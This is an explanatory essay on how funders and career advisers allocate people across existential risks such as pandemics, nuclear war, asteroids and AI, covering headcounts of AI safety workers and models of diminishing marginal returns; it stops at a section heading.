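# How researchers and funders allocate talent across existential risks with long horizons

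## What the decision is and who makes it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Relatively few people work full-time to reduce such risks, and much of the danger may be decades away. A small community of researchers, career advisers and charitable funders has tried to reason systematically about which risk the next skilled person should work on, and whether that person should start now or prepare for later.

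Suppose a 27-year-old biologist has just finished a doctorate on viruses. She could join a team that sequences wastewater to catch new pathogens early, start near the bottom in AI policy, or stay in ordinary medical research and work on a malaria vaccine. A funder with money for one salary could pay for any of these. One such funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which supported late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine and also funds work on biosecurity and AI safety (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

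### Which risks count, and when they fall

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is both global and terminal. On this definition a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not count, however horrible, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from it. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* makes the same point by comparing a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but far worse if we also count the generations that would have followed. A reader who gives future people little weight will care less about that distinction but still has a reason to reduce the risk, because cutting the chance of a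 catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point would save about 80 million present lives in expectation.

The main risks to choose among are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, AI and asteroids. On pathogens, Bostrom cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones. He was less sure that an all-out nuclear war would wipe out humanity, because its effects on the climate were poorly understood, but he thought that uncertainty was reason enough to include it. The worry about AI is that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or that a few people will use such systems to seize lasting power.

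These risks differ in when they are likely to occur. Bostrom put the rate of impacts by asteroids a kilometre or more across at one every half a million years, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century, and extinction would probably take a larger one. The chance is much the same next century as in this one. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good), has a topic page called *Timing of existential risk mitigation* that accordingly treats asteroid risk as roughly even over time and contrasts it with climate change, whose larger effects come late. Nuclear risk has been present since the superpowers built up their arsenals, and could grow if other states did the same. The danger from engineered pathogens rises as the tools get less expensive. AI risk is concentrated around the arrival of a particular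 technology, and estimates of that date have changed a lot. When the philosopher Toby Ord wrote about the timing of this work for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, he relied on an expert survey whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. 80,000 Hours reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from fifty years away in 2020 to five. A biologist who plans to retrain for four years is relying on an assumption about such a date, even if she hasn't considered it.

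### Three questions in one decision

The choice in front of the biologist and the funder contains three questions: which problem, when, and which person.

Coefficient Giving chooses problems by three criteria that are now common among such funders. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives relative to its size, and tractability is how much progress a given increase in effort would bring. Using similar reasoning, 80,000 Hours puts loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics at the top of its list, nearly tied. It also estimates that the choice of problem can change a career's impact more than a hundredfold. Some data support that figure for health work in poor countries compared with social programmes in rich ones. The advisers think a further hundredfold is plausible for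 AI risk, but they base this on judgements about scale and neglect, not on measured outcomes.

When to work on a risk is a separate question from which risk to work on. The biologist might be right about pandemics and still do better to spend her next five years gaining skills or recruiting others, because, as Ord argues, people target work poorly when a threat is still far off. The work needed on a single risk also depends on the period. If climate change did great damage in the next ten years, the cause would probably be an unforeseen feedback effect, and preparing for that requires different work from reducing the slow accumulation of emissions.

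The choice also depends on the person. 80,000 Hours advises that it would make no sense for a great economist to drop everything and become a biologist, and that an excellent opening on a second-rank problem beats a mediocre one on the top problem. It also warns against ruling out dramatic changes too quickly, so its advice does not settle any particular case. It thinks pandemic prevention most needs people who can build organisations and do engineering, such as making cheaper protective equipment and running waste-water monitoring, so our virologist may know the subject but lack the skills most needed.

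Answering any of these questions requires a few terms from economics, which the example of a village laying sandbags against a rising river can illustrate. *Direct work* is work on the risk itself, such as filling and laying the bags. *Capacity building* makes later work larger or better aimed, as when a villager stops shovelling for an hour to phone twenty neighbours. The *marginal return* is what one more unit of work adds, given the work already done or expected, such as the extra stretch of wall that one more volunteer produces. That stretch may be long when only five people are working, but the next volunteer adds almost nothing when two hundred people are sharing thirty shovels. Economists call this pattern, in which each further unit of work adds less than the one before, *diminishing returns*. The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have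 happened without the action. If a villager lays a hundred bags that the fire brigade was about to lay anyway, the counterfactual effect of her work is very small.

The counterfactual effect of taking a job is hard to work out because it depends on the runner-up. If a biologist takes a post for which the runner-up was almost as good, her effect is the small difference between what the two would achieve in it, plus whatever the runner-up achieves elsewhere. Similarly, Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade working to make AI safer, only to find that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work without her.

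### Who decides

Nobody has the authority to send a virologist to a post. Individuals, organisations and funders each hold part of the decision.

An individual controls her own training, what she applies for and when she leaves, but not whether a suitable post exists or whether she gets it. 80,000 Hours puts the usual acceptance rate for job applications at between 1% and 10%. It also publishes much of the advice available to individuals. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it after Ord had shown Todd data on how widely health treatments differ in cost-effectiveness. Its top priority has since moved from global poverty to factory farming and then to existential risks, and in 2016 it wrote that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes. One person it advised, Neel Nanda, was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or a master's degree.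 The advisers introduced him to researchers and helped him find internships, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. Nanda credits the advice with making the path look realistic, but we can't tell from his case alone how likely he was to find it on his own.

Organisations such as universities, institutes, companies and government agencies decide how many posts there are, who fills them and who supervises newcomers. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, for example, did much to make existential risk an academic subject. Bostrom founded it in 2005 and, according to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, directed it for its entire existence. The institute's closing statement records that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining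 contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. The institute could not add people in its last four years, however much applicants or donors valued its work.

A funder controls money and the conditions attached to it. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund, separate from its AI and biosecurity funds, that has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, including grants for research fellowships, field-building and people changing careers. Grants like these can make the biologist's move affordable, but a funder can't make her want to move or supervise her after she does.

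These bodies are not independent. The founders of 80,000 Hours first encountered the argument about future generations through researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Coefficient Giving funds groups that promote high-impact giving and careers. Agreement among these bodies on priorities is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected ones would be.

### Why people are not like money

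A funder can move next year's budget from malaria to biosecurity with little more than a decision, but moving malaria researchers is harder. Todd drew this contrast in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). Under the test he proposed, a field is short of a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would add much more progress than a sum equal to the worker's salary. AI safety was one of his examples. Two academic centres had just raised large grants for it but might not be able to fill the posts, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested.

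People are also less interchangeable than money. Todd's team asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two professors named sums in the millions. Four answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and Todd himself saw many complications, but the spread suggests that the number of researchers is a poor measure of talent. Pay doesn't reflect the differences either. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalls that many of the biomedical researchers his team interviewed thought the best often produce far more, yet laboratories in effect have to pay them the same as others. 80,000 Hours later decided that even "talent" was too broad a term. It now argues that fields lack specific skills, and that a shortage often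 exists precisely because most able people don't fit the narrow profile required.

People also decide for themselves where to work, and salary is only one of the things they care about. Raising salaries also costs more than it seems to. If an employer with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, the new hire costs 1.1 times the old salary and the raises for the other ten add up to one more old salary, so hiring the eleventh person costs about twice what each employee cost before. Working time is also harder to divide than money. A donor can give 30% of her income to a cause, but few jobs let her give it 30% of her working time.

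Finally, nobody can save a year of work for later. A funder who sees no good use for its money this year can invest it, and at a real return of 3% the sum doubles in about 23 years. A person can do at most one year of work per year, as 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* observed in 2021, and a year spent on something useless is lost. Training is a partial exception because it builds career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more productive. But that capital stays with one person, who may lose interest, burn out or leave.

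Todd grants that money and people can still always be converted into each other at some rate, given high enough salaries or enough time for training. Shortages can also ease quickly. 80,000 Hours describes posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier but then drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell the top ones apart. Someone who begins a long training to fill a current shortage may therefore find that it has ended by the time they finish.

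### Why results give so little guidance

In most fields, people can eventually tell when talent has been badly allocated. A company that puts its people on the wrong product loses money. Medical researchers can run trials, and public health officials can measure results. For example, after a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority acted, a follow-up found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Coefficient Giving, which cites this example, acknowledges that a fall in the probability of catastrophic bioterrorism is so hard to measure that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants is less useful in that area.

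Observers can learn little from the outcome about whether work on existential risk helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic is one in 1,000, and a programme halves it. The chance of seeing no such pandemic in fifty years rises from about 95% to about 97.5%. Even if hundreds of people spent their careers on the programme, fifty years without a pandemic would reveal almost nothing about whether it worked, because that was the likely result either way. If the risk instead led to extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Bostrom made this a defining difficulty of the subject, because people learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which existential risks do not allow.

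Smaller disasters offer some evidence. COVID-19 most likely killed over 20 million people, and it tested stockpiles, vaccines and surveillance that would also matter in something worse. There is less evidence for AI, where 80,000 Hours says progress is much harder to recognise than in global health or pandemic prevention. Funders use substitutes for direct evidence. Coefficient Giving sets intermediate goals for such causes and ranks grants against one another by qualitative judgement. For the biologist's post, an intermediate goal might be the number of days between the first infections and the first alarm from the waste water. Funders can measure that delay, but they still have to judge how much shortening it would lower the chance of extinction.

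## Counting the people already at work on each risk

Funders can learn little from results, so they rely on what they can observe beforehand, such as how many people already work on a risk. That number largely determines how neglected the risk is. Nobody keeps a register of these people, so someone has to build the count, and that person's choices can change the total severalfold.

### How a headcount is made

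To count the people working on a risk, an analyst lists the organisations involved, estimates how many staff each has, converts those staff into full-time equivalents (FTEs), and decides whose work to include. One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on a risk count as one FTE.

Suppose our biologist wants to know how many people already monitor wastewater for pathogens, and finds two groups. One is a university laboratory where 12 people each spend half their time looking for unknown viruses. The other is a health agency with 40 staff, 10 of whom test sewage for polio full-time. She could report 52 people if she counts everyone listed on the groups' websites, 16 full-time equivalents if she counts only work on wastewater, or six if she counts only the search for unknown viruses.

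Real counts vary just as much. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* put the number working directly on existential risk from AI at around 400, about three quarters of them in technical research. It counted around 800 more in complementary roles, and including them triples the total. The estimate of 800 was highly uncertain, and even the 400 had a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

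The count depends as much on how the subject is defined as on which roles are included. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory classed 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 as safety research, according to Semafor's 2024 article *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Its broad definition went beyond existential risks. Under a narrower definition, only 66 of about 11,000 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2021, or 0.6%, were safety papers. The two projects looked at different sets of papers, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

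### The AI safety count of 2022 and 2025

In 2022 one analyst estimated that about 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety research and about 100 on other AI safety work, such as policy and governance. In September 2025 the same analyst updated these estimates to about 600 and 500. For the update, the analyst found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The analyst described the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The technical list had 70 entries, including Anthropic at 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15. The non-technical list had 45 entries, and the largest was the European AI Office at 50 FTEs.

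People who knew the organisations soon offered corrections. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was listed at 10 FTEs, but a researcher there estimated about 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on anything relevant to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation. Apart Research appeared twice, once at 10 and once at 40, and several Chinese groups were missing.

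These errors partly cancel out, but one reader suspected that they led to an undercount overall. The analyst's figures for past years had risen between the two editions, as if each new search had found groups that earlier ones missed. The reader suggested that the 2025 figure of 600 technical staff might therefore be too low by 50% to 100%, which would put the true number at 900 to 1,200. But the analyst had also changed the method, and that change alone would raise the figures for earlier years, so the rise is weaker evidence of an undercount. The 2022 edition assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 edition gave each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

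It also distorts the growth rate. The analyst fitted a curve to the 2025 data and got 21% annual growth in technical FTEs, but inflated early years make growth look slower than it was. Comparing the two published totals instead gives 26% a year for technical staff and 71% for everyone else. The 71% rate is especially doubtful. One reader of the 2022 count argued that its non-technical figure should be about 55, because it included entire research institutes whose staff mostly worked on other things. The 2025 list also includes campaign groups such as PauseAI, at 20 FTEs, while the 2022 count mainly covered researchers.

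### Where a few thousand could come from

Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, argues that the 2025 total of 1,100 may be too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AI that could compete with humans at most valuable mental work.

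Company staff account for some of the difference. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to her column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people among more than 11,000 employees. The 2025 lists have about 105 FTEs at the first three companies and no entry for xAI.

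Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including people who try to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis, participants in bug bounty programs, and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, three of the companies called the figures too low. Anthropic objected that 119 "materially understates" the number of its staff whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. All three declined to supply their own figures. Replacing the 105 with Glass.ai's 373 raises the total from 1,100 to just under 1,400. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from people outside these companies, or from company staff whom Glass.ai missed.

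Universities probably account for much of it. The classification of conference papers found 999 on AI safety at the two conferences held so far in 2026. The people who ran it could retrieve the full text of 954, and they checked the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements against a list of safety organisations and funders. Only 150 papers had a confirmed link to one. The check could miss some links, and a count of papers can't be read as a count of FTEs, since a doctoral student may write one safety paper and then return to another subject. But if roughly five papers in six come from outside the known organisations, a list of those organisations will miss many of the people doing the research.

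Another estimate from 80,000 Hours is harder to reconcile with Qureshi's, although Qureshi wrote for the same organisation. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend and on keeping them in check if they don't. It estimates that many other AI risks have only tens of people working on each. Adding several groups of that size to 1,000 does not produce a few thousand, so the two estimates probably differ on who counts as working on the problem.

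A more thorough count may settle some of this. In spring 2026 MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to record the headcount and yearly spending of every organisation in the field. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), the contractor's notes, describes the difficulties but leaves the totals for MATS to publish. One man held senior positions at four organisations, because he had funded many groups and often took a leadership or advisory role in them. The contractor had spent weeks working on AI safety but appeared in no organisation's headcount. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI and the rest to subjects such as biosecurity and climate.

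The notes also show errors in the 2025 lists. The lists include 10 FTEs for the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the contractor found that it is a network with no staff of its own and almost no budget. The lists also omit Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group with 34 employees.

### Pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids

For pandemics, 80,000 Hours estimates funding instead of the number of people working on the risk. It puts philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention at $1 billion, compared with $6–10 billion a year for climate change. It thinks total spending aimed at worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion, though the true amount could be far lower.

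Converting such a sum into a headcount requires knowing how it is spent. If employing one person costs $200,000 a year with overheads, $1 billion pays for 5,000 people. If four fifths of the money goes on masks, laboratory equipment and lamps that sterilise the air, the rest pays for only 1,000. In AI, the company Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, it has raised $3 billion in two years and has an estimated 50 employees. It would dominate a ranking of AI safety groups by money but rank far lower by staff. It has also published so little that outsiders can't tell how much of its work concerns safety.

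Staff totals at large institutions are another poor guide. To show how few people work on AI risks, Qureshi notes that the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, employs 3,000–4,000 people and the World Health Organization more than 8,000. But the figure for AI covers only people who focus on particular dangers, while the other two cover all staff. A WHO accountant or childbirth specialist does little to prevent a pandemic that ends civilisation. A vaccine researcher at a drug company may do a lot to prevent one without ever thinking about human extinction, but no list of biosecurity organisations would include her.

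Nuclear risk makes it even harder to decide who counts. A diplomat who negotiates limits on warheads clearly belongs in the total. An engineer at a weapons laboratory who designs locks against unauthorised use arguably does too, although her employer builds bombs. If her work is classified, outsiders may never learn that the job exists. For asteroids, the difficulty more often comes from part-time work and spending on equipment. An astronomer may discover a dangerous object while using a telescope for something else, and a spacecraft built to deflect one can take a large budget while adding few permanent jobs.

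| Date | Source | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First organisation count | FTEs in AI safety, mainly researchers | About 300 technical, 100 other |
| January 2023 | *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* | People working directly on existential risk from AI; people in complementary roles | About 400; about 800 |
| September 2025 | Updated organisation count | FTEs at known AI safety organisations, including campaigners | About 600 technical, 500 other |
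| February 2026 | Qureshi | People focused on the most important risks from advanced AI | A few thousand |
| March 2026 | Mint | Safety staff at four AI companies, broadly defined | 373 |
| Undated, after mid-2025 | 80,000 Hours | People working on AI alignment and control | About 1,000 |
| Undated, after mid-2025 | 80,000 Hours | Philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention | $1 billion |
| Undated, after mid-2025 | 80,000 Hours | All spending aimed at worst-case pandemics | Probably under $10 billion |

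Only the two organisation counts share an author and a broadly similar method, and even they differ in whom they include. Adding the 373 company staff to the other AI figures would count some people twice, because the groups overlap. The two pandemic rows are in dollars, so they can't show whether more or fewer people work on pandemics than on AI.

### People who count the same but contribute differently

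A first-year researcher counts the same as the founder of a subfield in a headcount. One reader of the 2022 count brought up Price's law, a rule of thumb that half the output of a field comes from the square root of its number of contributors. Half the output would come from 20 people in a field of 400, 33 in a field of 1,100, and 57 in a field of 3,300. If the rule holds, a headcount that is off by a factor of three puts the size of the most productive group off by a factor of only 1.7.

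The analyst behind the organisation counts used a different rule, Lotka's law:

Y = C / Xⁿ

Here Y is the number of people who publish X pieces, C is the number who publish exactly one, and n sets how steeply Y falls as X rises. On the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, about 80 people had published one post in the previous six months, and n was about 2.3. The formula implies about 16 people with two posts and six with three. Doubling C doubles the number of people at every level of output, so under this rule the most productive group grows in proportion to the field. The two rules therefore have different implications for a larger headcount. Both also measure output by the number of publications, but a single post that changes how others work may be worth more than fifty that don't.

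### Using a count that could be wrong by a factor of three

If the 2025 total of 1,100 could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure is between about 370 and 3,300. Whether that range matters depends on what the total is compared with. If the other figure is also uncertain by a factor of three, and the two errors run in opposite directions, the ratio between the figures can be wrong by a factor of nine.

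Some conclusions hold even if the estimates are off by a factor of nine. 80,000 Hours puts climate finance from all sources at about $1.6 trillion, at least 160 times its upper estimate for spending on worst-case pandemics. If that ratio were nine times too high, the true ratio would still be about 18 to 1, so a funder can safely conclude that climate change receives far more money. For philanthropic money alone, the ratio is between 6 and 10 to 1, and a ninefold error could eliminate the difference. It is even less certain whether AI or pandemic prevention has fewer people working on it, so the biologist should not choose between them on that basis. An error in the headcount will also affect any calculation that assumes each additional person adds less as a field grows.

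Trends can be more reliable than totals if the counting method makes the same errors every year. The classification of conference papers used one method throughout, and the share of papers on AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Its definition of AI safety may be too broad or too narrow, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The organisation counts are weaker evidence of growth because the later count includes groups that the earlier one missed.

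A person choosing a job may learn more from a narrow count that she can check herself, though narrow counts can mislead too. The same classification found only nine papers on AI control in eight years, yet the 2025 list gives 10 FTEs to a single organisation in that area, Redwood Research, and much safety work never appears at a conference. But if the biologist finds six groups that monitor waste water for new pathogens, she can ask all six how many people do the work she would do, whether they are full-time, and which groups she has missed.

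## Estimating what one more person adds to a problem

The biologist can learn from a headcount how crowded a problem is. To estimate how much good she would do by joining, she also has to consider how much harm the problem could cause and how much progress extra work would bring.

### Three ratios that multiply

Advisers usually combine the three criteria that Coefficient Giving uses to choose problems: importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns them into quantities that multiply to give the good done per extra person. Written as ratios, they are:

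importance = good done / share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in work

neglectedness = proportional increase in work / extra person

The share solved and the increase in work each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel when the factors are multiplied, leaving the good done per extra person.

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and 500 people work on it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 1,000 lives a year. One more person increases the work by 0.2%. If each 1% increase in work solves 0.1% of the problem, that person solves 0.02% of it and saves 20 lives a year. If 5,000 people already worked on the disease and nothing else changed, one more person would save two lives a year.

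80,000 Hours measures tractability, which it calls solvability, by the fraction of a problem that doubling the work on it would solve. It then scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. A problem gets 16 points for importance if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10%, 6 for neglectedness if 1,000 people work on it full-time, and 6 for solvability if doubling the work would solve a tenth of it. The total, 28, corresponds to one extra person reducing existential risk by 0.001%, which is a tenth of 10% divided among 1,000 people. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on such absolute figures and uses the scores only to compare problems.

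The equation can't be wrong, because it only breaks one quantity into parts, but it is easy to misuse. An analyst who takes the scale of all pandemics but counts only the staff of wastewater projects will conclude that the problem is both enormous and neglected. Multiplying averages can also mislead, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows with two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but you have only a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost trivial. A coin toss decides which one you get. The average reward is about $500 and the average chance of success is about 50%, which suggests that the hour is worth $250. It is worth about $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle you will almost certainly fail to solve. Multiplying averages would overestimate the value of extra research on AI risk in the same way if AI is most dangerous in the cases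 where that research helps least.

### Returns when nobody knows how hard the problem is

Tractability is usually the hardest of the three factors to estimate, because it requires a forecast of what future work will achieve. Nobody can say, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it will take to build an economical fusion reactor or to settle the Goldbach conjecture, an unproven claim about prime numbers, whereas anyone can roughly price a laptop for every child. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to handle this difficulty in a 2014 series of essays.

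Cotton-Barratt assumed that such a problem has a fixed difficulty D, so that it is solved completely once the work on it reaches D and any less work achieves nothing. We don't know D, but we may be willing to say that it lies between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, and that it is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between them. This is a log-uniform distribution, meaning that it is flat on a logarithmic scale. He suggested a rough test of whether we are ignorant enough to use it, which is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

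On the logarithmic scale, the distance from *a* to *b* is ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm. Once people have done *x* units of work, they have covered ln(x/a) of that distance. So:

chance of success by x = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The marginal return is the slope of this curve. Since the slope of ln(x) is 1/x:

chance added by one more unit of work = 1 / (x ln(b/a))

For example, let *a* be 100 person-years and *b* be 1,000,000. Then ln(b/a) is about 9.2, and each tenfold range has a 25% chance of containing D.

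| Total work, in person-years | Chance of success by then | Added by one more person-year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.0011 |
| 100,000 | 75% | 0.00011 |

Each doubling of the total adds about 7.5 percentage points, so going from 100,000 to 200,000 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 but takes a hundred times as much work.

These are the chances before anyone starts work. If people have already done *x* units of work without success, and would have recognised a solution, they know that D is greater than *x*. This rules out the lower part of the range, and the marginal return becomes 1 / (x ln(b/x)). In the example, the return is now 0.014 percentage points at 1,000 person-years and 0.0022 at 10,000, so it falls by a factor of about 7 instead of 10. Cotton-Barratt also tried a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, and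 again found a return proportional to 1/x.

The expected good done is the chance of success multiplied by the value of a solution. If solving the problem would remove a 1% chance of human extinction, one more person-year after the first 1,000 lowers that chance by about one in a million and saves about 8,700 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. After the first 10,000, it saves about 870. Both figures depend on limits invented for the example, but their ratio does not.

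In this model neglectedness is 1/x and tractability is 1/ln(b/a). The upper limit enters only through a logarithm, so a bad guess about it changes the estimate little. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, illustrated this with fusion research. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The expected benefit per extra dollar is then (1,000 / 5) × 0.5 / ln(100), or about $22. If reaching the same 50% chance took 10,000 times the present total, the benefit would still be about $11. By contrast, an analyst who overstates *x* by a factor of three understates the return by a factor of three, so errors in counting past work matter more than errors in guessing how much remains.

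For a one-off problem, *x* is all the work ever done on it, not the size of the current workforce. If a field has grown steadily by 25% a year, its total work is about five times the latest year's. If a risk has a deadline, *x* should also include the work that people will do before then. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes this when comparing early and late risks.

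The model also corrects a common overestimate. Suppose the world will put 10,000 person-years into a problem, a group of newcomers could add 2,000, and their best guess is that solving it takes 11,000. If they treat that guess as certain, they will conclude that their work turns failure into success. If the difficulty is instead log-uniform between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years, their work raises the chance of success by only about two percentage points. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends "moderate fatalism" about such problems, which means expecting that one's help probably won't decide the outcome and judging whether the small added chance justifies the effort.

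### Do real fields behave this way?

Preventing pandemics requires work on many problems, including masks, detection, vaccines and laboratory safety. Cotton-Barratt extended his argument to fields like this. He assumed that the difficulty of their problems is spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems don't systematically bring larger benefits, and that no single solution is far more valuable than the others. For example, a field might contain ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take ten and ten that take a hundred. If people start with the easiest, the three batches take 10, 100 and 1,000 person-years, but each yields about the same benefit, so returns are again roughly logarithmic.

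Returns remain roughly logarithmic even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. In one of his simulations, a field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and people divided their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. The marginal return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of what it had been after 200, compared with a fifth under strictly logarithmic returns.

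As evidence, Cotton-Barratt cites new drugs in the United States, whose number has grown roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. We would expect this pattern if returns were logarithmic, though he grants that the loss of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from outside research, childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa. Expanding it in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 money. Organisations such as the vaccine alliance Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes now open to donors cost around $3,000 per life saved.

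The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. If output grows with the square root of work, a tenfold increase in past work cuts the marginal return to about a third of its earlier level, rather than to a tenth as the logarithmic formula implies. AI safety is a young field, so the logarithmic formula may exaggerate how much its recent growth has reduced the value of one more researcher. But the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough proxy for progress.

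### Critical mass and known costs

Some problems need a minimum effort before anyone can solve them. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, and $2 million could not have delivered one to billions of people. Early spending mattered only because far more was sure to follow. The logarithmic rule does not account for this, since it implies that the step from $1 million to $2 million was as valuable as the step from $100 billion to $200 billion.

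An extra person below the critical mass can still be valuable if she makes others more likely to join. She also has expected value because people rarely know where the threshold is. Suppose a new field needs between one and ten people before it can produce anything, with each number equally likely. Each of the first ten recruits then has a 10% chance of completing the minimum, so the expected return is the same for each of them. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase while fewer than 100 people work on an issue, but thinks this is more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas. A fourth member might allow a laboratory to run an experiment around the clock, but that doesn't mean the 4,000th person in biosecurity adds more than the 3,999th.

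The logarithmic model is also wrong for problems whose cost people can estimate. If a city needs a million protective masks for its essential workers, the second hundred thousand may protect about as many people as the first, and the return drops to zero once everyone has one. A railway with a known budget follows a different pattern, because a line abandoned at 99% complete carries no trains. In both cases the planner should use the known cost directly. It is often better to divide the problem. A pandemic planner can estimate the cost of masks and sewage sampling, and keep the logarithmic curve for questions such as how to recognise a pathogen nobody has seen before.

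### Neglect as a warning

The formula favours neglected problems, because 1/*x* is large when *x* is small, but experts may have neglected a problem because they saw no way to make progress on it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity during his time there, because nobody had a way to attack them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of ill health. Few institutes study its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think preventing it would be very hard.

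Worse, experts may avoid a problem because working on it is dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that Ord worries about asteroids but thinks research into deflecting them would be a bad idea. The same technology could steer an asteroid towards Earth, and mining or military projects might create more danger than they remove. An analyst who looked only at the size of the threat and the number of people working on it would miss this danger and recommend hiring more people.

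The usual reply is that people neglect problems for reasons unrelated to difficulty. 80,000 Hours notes that future generations can't vote or buy anything, so governments and markets have little incentive to protect them. It argues that if you care about something ten times as much as the average person, you should expect about ten times the impact, by your own standards, from working on it.

This reply is convincing if few qualified people have examined the problem, but much weaker if qualified people tried and gave up. The formula for work without success already accounts for some failure, since it rules out every difficulty below *x*, but not for people who looked at the problem and never started. The biologist could ask several virologists why so few of their colleagues search sewage for unknown pathogens. If they mention funding or career prospects, the neglect is a reason to join. If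 they explain that the signal disappears in the background of harmless viruses, she should lower her estimate of tractability.

### Problems that may not be tractable yet

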